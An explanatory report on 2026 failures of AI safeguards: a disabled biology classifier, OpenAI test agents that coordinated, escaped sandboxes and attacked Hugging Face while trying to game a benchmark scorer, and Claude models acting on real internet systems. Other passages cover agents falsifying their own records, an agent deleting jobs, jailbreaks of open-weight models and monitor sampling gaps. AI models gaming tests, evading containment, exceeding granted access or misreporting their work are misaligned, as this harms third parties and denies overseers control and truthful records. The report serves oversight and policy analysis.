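OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself limit what approved users can do. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help when an agent strays from the system it is supposed to test into someone else's. It helps much less against a thief with an approved account, who can say the victim's network is in scope.

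### If rivals don't restrict

A developer that restricts its model alone may only send customers and attackers elsewhere. So far the largest American developers have adopted similar restrictions. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, while Google limits what others can do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI do much the same with their models.

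Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, notes in *The Defender's Window* that since OpenAI began limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, other companies have released open-weight models with such capabilities. OpenAI's action plan in April had already said that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay concentrated, and argued for getting the tools to as many trusted defenders as possible before it spread. On that reasoning, a short lead is a reason to admit defenders faster, even though access will leak through some of the new accounts.

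## Incidents inside the companies: safeguards left off, and models that did harm before release

Classifiers protect only the traffic they run on, however carefully a developer chooses its users. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had been off for eleven months on platforms that about 50,000 people used. Later that month OpenAI explained how models it was still testing had broken into another company's systems. These incidents bear on whether developers keep their safeguards running and whether serious harm happens only after a model has users.

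### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and judge the answers, and uses their feedback in training. When it introduced stricter biology safeguards in May 2025, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. By the time the gap ended in April 2026, the contractors had generated about 133 million exchanges.

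Anthropic had left the vetting of these contractors to the vendors. It concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by its CB-1 threshold. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough.

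Because the logging was off, no reviewer had seen any of this traffic. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biology.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Neither of these | 62 |
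| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have helped with either research or building a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is probably right, since a novice would need dozens of exchanges, which would have left a long record. But a malicious contractor hired for red-teaming would have produced transcripts that looked like red-teaming. If one of the 378 was like this, there was about an 8% chance that it was among the 30 that staff read.

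Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was open, and rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it wrote that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms, and it raised February's rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Red-teamers had spent much of the same period attacking the classifiers and had found them hard to break. Their results were sound but did not cover where the classifiers were running.

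The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip exposed a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public and which ran without its biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

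The classifier gap was an ordinary operational failure in which somebody applied a setting too widely and nobody checked the result. A developer can easily guard against this by sending a request that the classifier should block through every route into its models each day, and investigating any answer. This check could have found the gap in its first week if it had covered the feedback platforms. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, a deployment with useless safeguards took three months to cross its risk threshold. Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months, although it involved 50,000 contractors, a much smaller group than the public.

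### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

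The first warning signs appeared during training, two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note for other agents on a shared internal service | |
| 26 May | Got internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Around this time, one team saw both the notes and the access |
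| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, closed the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained contact with each other and the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
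| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and found no sign that public models or datasets had changed, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The agents attacked two companies for eight days before OpenAI connected an alert on its own network to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

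#### Why they did it

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

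The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Some were impossible by mistake. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they got each string, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

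Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Others refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical". Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsifications they saw were small, but investigators and automated monitors both rely on those records.

### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

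OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers and also without its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. The company now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that running the models with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

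OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so testing them on the same incident makes them look more effective than they are. Staff also got warnings in May and June, but the tests continued, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI's most useful change may therefore be its rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

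Safeguards against users could not have prevented this attack, because no user was involved. Refusals, identity checks and bans are all designed for cases where a person asks for something harmful. The calculation of expected harm from misuse also starts with the number of people who make an attempt, which was zero in this case.

The safety process also creates part of the danger. Developers decide which models need strong safeguards by measuring what the models can do without them, so they have to run a dangerous model unguarded to learn how dangerous it is. But a developer can switch off the classifier that blocks hacking requests and still run a monitor that stops an agent from leaving the test. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. It has also quarantined the research model's weights, isolated its sandboxes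 more strictly and begun training models to stop when a task is broken. The incident added to calls to slow development, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A more capable agent can find flaws that the sandbox's builders missed, as these agents did. Containment then depends partly on whether the model tries to get out, which depends on its training.

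### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester had left the internet connected by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, whereas its case for its released models rests on having several layers.

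In one case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Better isolation would have made that mistake harmless, but a model that dismisses a correct warning in its own reasoning could do the same in ordinary use.

The earliest of the three incidents, in April, also went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search then found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic discovered it in August.

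Such events are easy to miss because they are rare. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of test runs with unintended internet access at 141,006. If each of the three incidents was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests.

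The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. After these incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects an attempt to leave a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify isolation before every test and confirm that each task is solvable.

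Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents. When a task rewards cheating, or can't be done without it, a model can learn to pursue a high score by any means available. Over 10% of the training environments in Anthropic's regular mix had needed repair that spring. To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that encouraged cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents.

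### Agents at work inside the company

A model can do harm before release during testing or when its developer uses it for its own work, often with more access than any customer has. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public launch, but Anthropic reviewed it before internal use and first used it in places with better controls.

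Mowshowitz describes an accident at Anthropic that happened outside any test. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent a loosely defined task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start further agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed when the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident, but a less visible mistake could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

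Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, like its public classifiers, trades fewer false alarms for a greater risk of missing real problems. An automated first stage flags suspicious activity, and a second stage narrows the flags to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Coverage is thorough for the most common coding tools but much less thorough elsewhere, and the monitors sample only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent takes ten harmful steps in that traffic, the monitors have about a 2% chance of sampling any of them.

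In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the estimate because it was less certain. Mowshowitz was inclined to say "medium", partly because Anthropic relies on noticing when a model misbehaves, yet had failed to notice its models on the open internet.

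### Outside evaluators inside the company

After these incidents, both companies agreed to let outsiders work inside them. In one such investigation, OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more and had them back twice, for six days in all. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and could run their own experiments, using about $400,000 of free computing credits but taking no payment.

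However, OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's response and its planned repairs. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings of May and June mainly from OpenAI. No outsider checked these facts in this investigation, although they bear most directly on whether a company acts when its safeguards raise an alarm.

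OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although they had used more than 100 in their private report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

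Reviewers can still criticize a company that gives them access to non-public material. METR used such material from Anthropic in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In October 2026 Anthropic made such access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can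 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with banks is generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can compel a bank to answer and penalise it. METR's staff can report a problem, but they have no authority to make Anthropic fix it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

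Embedded evaluators seem likely to help most with failures like the classifier gap. They can ask for a list of every route into a model and test each one, without sharing the staff's assumptions about which routes matter. An attack that unfolds in days is harder for them to handle. Wijk and colleagues had weeks between their first visit and their report, and they still had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Stopping an attack takes live monitoring and a person with authority to end the test, because transcripts read afterwards can only help explain what happened.

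METR also wants outside investigators to examine what caused an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this would include searching the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Ideally, investigators could also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. That would require much more access than reading transcripts does, and a good deal of the company's computing power.

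### Failures that nobody has found or published

The published cases don't show how common such failures are. In several, the company learned of the problem by luck or because someone else disclosed it.

| Failure | How long before the company noticed | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview and other models | Several weeks | An outside tip |
| Three Claude incidents in tests | Up to three months | OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident |
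| Claude Opus 4.6 on other organisations' systems | About seven months | A wider search of old transcripts |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | About eight days | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own network |
| Unmonitored agents at Anthropic | Not published | Deleted jobs |

Anthropic wrote that the classifier gap made it think other, similar problems it didn't know about were more likely. The Next Web said in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had fewer failures, or may not have looked for them. Anthropic looked for the Claude incidents only after OpenAI had published about its own failures, so when a company doesn't disclose its failures, others lose a reason to check for theirs.

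Companies also keep some known failures private. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and messages to review part of its August report, and published the model's review. The review objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment when it could have described the incident in general terms, but readers can't judge whether the redaction was justified.

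Embedded evaluators could help estimate how many failures remain unfound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff find 12 failures in three months, and evaluators searching separately find 8, including 6 that the staff also found. The staff therefore found three quarters of the failures that the evaluators did. If they found the same share of all failures, there were about 16 in total, about two of which neither group found. The true number would be higher if some failures are hard for anyone to find, such as one on a platform that neither group thinks to check.

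## Models outside the developer's control: downloaded, stolen and copied

Anthropic could switch its classifiers back on once it knew they were missing. A developer can't do that when its model runs on someone else's computers, where its classifiers, access controls and monitoring don't apply.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so it comes with a downloaded model, but further training can undo those changes. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported that anyone could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Davies saw real progress in the safeguards of closed models, but much less in safeguards against attackers who can change the weights.

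An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but three different jailbreaks each worked almost every time. One of them, which someone had published on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on the new model and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company can still add a classifier or close an account. It can't do either for downloaded copies, which will keep the weakness for as long as anyone runs them.

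In August 2026 Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) gave its model GLM-5.3 to trusted partners before publishing the weights, and added request screening, monitoring and refusal training. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

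*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic published the study and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but FAR.AI had found much the same weakness in DeepSeek's model.

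### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Retraining a model can easily bring back knowledge it has learned to withhold, but it should be harder to teach it knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch on different selections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens.

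O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms common in papers on potentially dangerous biology. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and removed those it labelled risky. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first check, including a lot of harmless biology. Even the two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

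The researchers measured the effect using harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could guess. They also tested the models without showing them the answer choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

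O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), the filtering still gave substantial protection. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not regain any of the removed knowledge.

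However, the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text in the models' original training. The result is good evidence about an attacker with a small budget, but weak evidence about a state that could retrain for months. The models were also tiny compared with current ones, and a larger model might relearn faster.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper needs the model less. But a novice may still need help understanding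 the paper, which a filtered model can provide.

#### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the same idea to cyberattacks when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

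Moonshot then tested how often the model could write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The scores for the other two models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
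| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. An attacker who fails on one flaw can try another, so a model that succeeds four times in five is almost as useful as one that succeeds nine times in ten. An attacker who wants the few extra points can download DeepSeek's model instead.

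The measure probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the training data from the start. Second, knowledge of hacking is harder to separate from legitimate knowledge. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model that can't understand how programs fail would be a poor programmer.

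### How far behind the open models are

Missing safeguards matter more as downloadable models improve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. When Kimi's weights came out in November, it was 64 days, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 at its release in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

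Other researchers have used different tests to measure the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. The Decoder reports an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

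| Estimate | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | about 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some of these figures are too low. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the score may overstate how well the model does real work. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

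Many businesses already find open-weight models good enough. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples of American companies using Chinese models. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

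Companies that host open models could restore some of the missing safeguards by running classifiers and banning customers. Forkast, a news site, puts the size of Kimi K3's weights at 1.4 terabytes, which would need about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips to hold in memory. Few novices own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or use a host. But an attacker can look for a host without these safeguards, or use a smaller model.

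### How long a closed model's safeguards matter

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, even perfect safeguards keep that ability from attackers only until an unguarded model has it too. Going by the average gap, that takes about four months.

About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at building exploits. Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September, and in one test it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). To keep this level of ability from the public, Anthropic restricted access for the first nine weeks and relied on Fable's safeguards for the remaining three months. Two House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

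More complex abilities seem to spread more slowly. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but leading closed models did better.

Anthropic first applied its stricter biology protections to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months in biology too, equally capable ones became available for download between September 2025 and March 2026. In that case, the classifiers on Anthropic's models no longer prevent people who can run a large open model from getting that level of help. The loss of protection may be small, since Hong and colleagues found that models of that generation gave novices little help in the laboratory.

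Safeguards still matter for what newer closed models can do. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. By the same reckoning, an equally capable model could become available for anyone to download sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. Open-weight developers could delay this by removing the relevant biology from their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but nobody can remove it from the models already released.

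A delay of a few months helps defenders most when they can use it quickly. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000. Defenders therefore have to find and fix flaws during the delay, and maintainers also have to get the updates to users before an attacker reads the fixes.

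### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have its newest abilities without any delay and could remove its safeguards, as people can with downloaded models. The company couldn't then cut off the thief's access, as it can when someone steals an access key.

An early leak came in 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model and someone posted them online within about a week. Thefts from closed developers would be harder to learn about, because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file and has little reason to announce it.

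The protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 require two people to authorise access to the weights and limit how fast data can leave its systems. The limit helps because the weights are large files. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, in about four hours. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take more than five months, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the best-resourced states.

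Tests of a model's safeguards don't measure how well it is protected from theft, so a model could resist every jailbreak and still be easy to steal. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters before anyone stopped them. The agents had an advantage over outside attackers because they started inside the network, but a bribed employee would have the same advantage.

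### Copying through a model's answers

A company can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but companies that keep their weights private forbid rivals to do it with theirs. The copy may have none of the original's safeguards.

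The evidence of illicit distillation consists mostly of accusations. Forkast reports that Anthropic publicly described a case involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Claude Fable. The two House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers. Part of the committees' evidence is classified.

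The dates limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable for its K3 model. Fortune (2026) was already comparing K3 with Fable on 16 July. Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days by then because of American export controls. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, copying Fable could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyber exploits than the leading American models, which The Decoder considers consistent with distillation. The gap may exist because Fable's safeguards block most exploit work, so a copier can't collect those answers. If so, a classifier also slows the spread of a dangerous ability to other models. The effect didn't last long here, since K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's exploit test three months later.

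A developer can fight copying with identity checks, bans and monitoring, but classifiers for harmful content do little to stop someone who wants ordinary answers in bulk. If 24,000 accounts each send 50 requests a day, the copier gets 1.2 million answers a day, and every account looks like a moderately busy customer. Investigators have to find links between the accounts, such as shared payment details or similar wording. The House committees recommend that companies share information about such campaigns and that the government penalise those behind them.

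Restricting a model to a few hundred vetted organisations makes it harder to copy, because anyone trying to copy it has fewer accounts to hide among. But a company that earns its money by selling its models' answers can't restrict every model this way.

### The case for open weights

Independent safety research often requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues could test retraining because they had full control of their models, and they released the models so that others could repeat the work. Researchers who want to do the same with a closed model need the company's permission, and may have to let the company redact what they write.

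Open models also lower prices. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes very large savings once an open model can do a task that previously required a closed one. Mozilla gives examples of work that no commercial provider was likely to help with, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease on a phone with no signal.

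A hospital or law firm that doesn't want a provider to keep its conversations can run an open model on its own computers. This keeps the conversations private by giving up monitoring, so it protects criminals equally well. Owning a copy also protects against losing access, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model. When Anthropic suspended Fable for 19 days in June, its customers had to wait or use something else.

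Defenders also benefit from open models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws. Moonshot argues that open models can help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. That would help the small organisations that closed companies' programmes for trusted defenders tend to miss. Moonshot also says it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier takes the argument seriously, but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison because it rests on Moonshot's own test.

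Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, considers the danger overstated. More than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, and Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It weakens the case only slightly, because a month is a short time for an investigation and a downloaded model leaves no records with its developer that could link it to an attack.

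In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the older DeepSeek family. It is unclear how much the model contributed, and the attacker might have succeeded with another one.

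Developers who are unsure whether to publish a model's weights have a reason to wait, because they can still publish later but can't take the weights back once they are out. Zhipu waited about three weeks at most. At the rate maintainers were fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported to them in November, they would have fixed roughly 300 of more than 5,000 in that time.

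## When safeguards fall short: delay, slow down or halt

Zhipu waited about three weeks before publishing its weights. A company that keeps its weights private can hold a model back for as long as it likes. Since August 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some of their work. These decisions are direct evidence on whether developers wait when their safeguards aren't good enough.

### What the companies held back

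*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement of 30 November that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The company pushed back some launches after finding that its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. A late launch costs Anthropic revenue, whereas Fable 5's block on biology questions in June mainly burdened biologists. Amodei's statement gives no measure of how far the classifiers fell short, so the public can't tell what result would end the pause.

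In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

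The delay may have slowed Anthropic less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post sharing the announcement on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models. It could then have used the same computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if the company let them see the original schedule and how it used its computers during the delay.

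Earlier pauses followed incidents. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after a model escaped its sandbox. The company later said that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story, links the September pause to several further incidents. In one, an agent in training got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

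Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions in tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. This is better than pausing for a fixed number of weeks, because the work resumes when the problem is fixed.

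AI companies do hold models back, and more often than skeptics would have predicted. But the known delays lasted weeks or a few months, most came after something had gone wrong, and the companies decided when to resume.

### Pressure to keep going

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment, made in earlier versions of its scaling policy, to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. Under the new version, a company with a lead over its competitors delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead. This gives the least protection when competition is closest. A developer two months ahead would delay for at most two months, and a developer level with its rivals wouldn't have to delay at all, even if its model were just as dangerous.

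Some defenders of voluntary policies accepted that companies might break their promises. They hoped that once several companies had adopted a practice, legislators would find it easier to require. That is a reasonable use for a voluntary policy, but it doesn't help much if a dangerous model arrives before the legislation.

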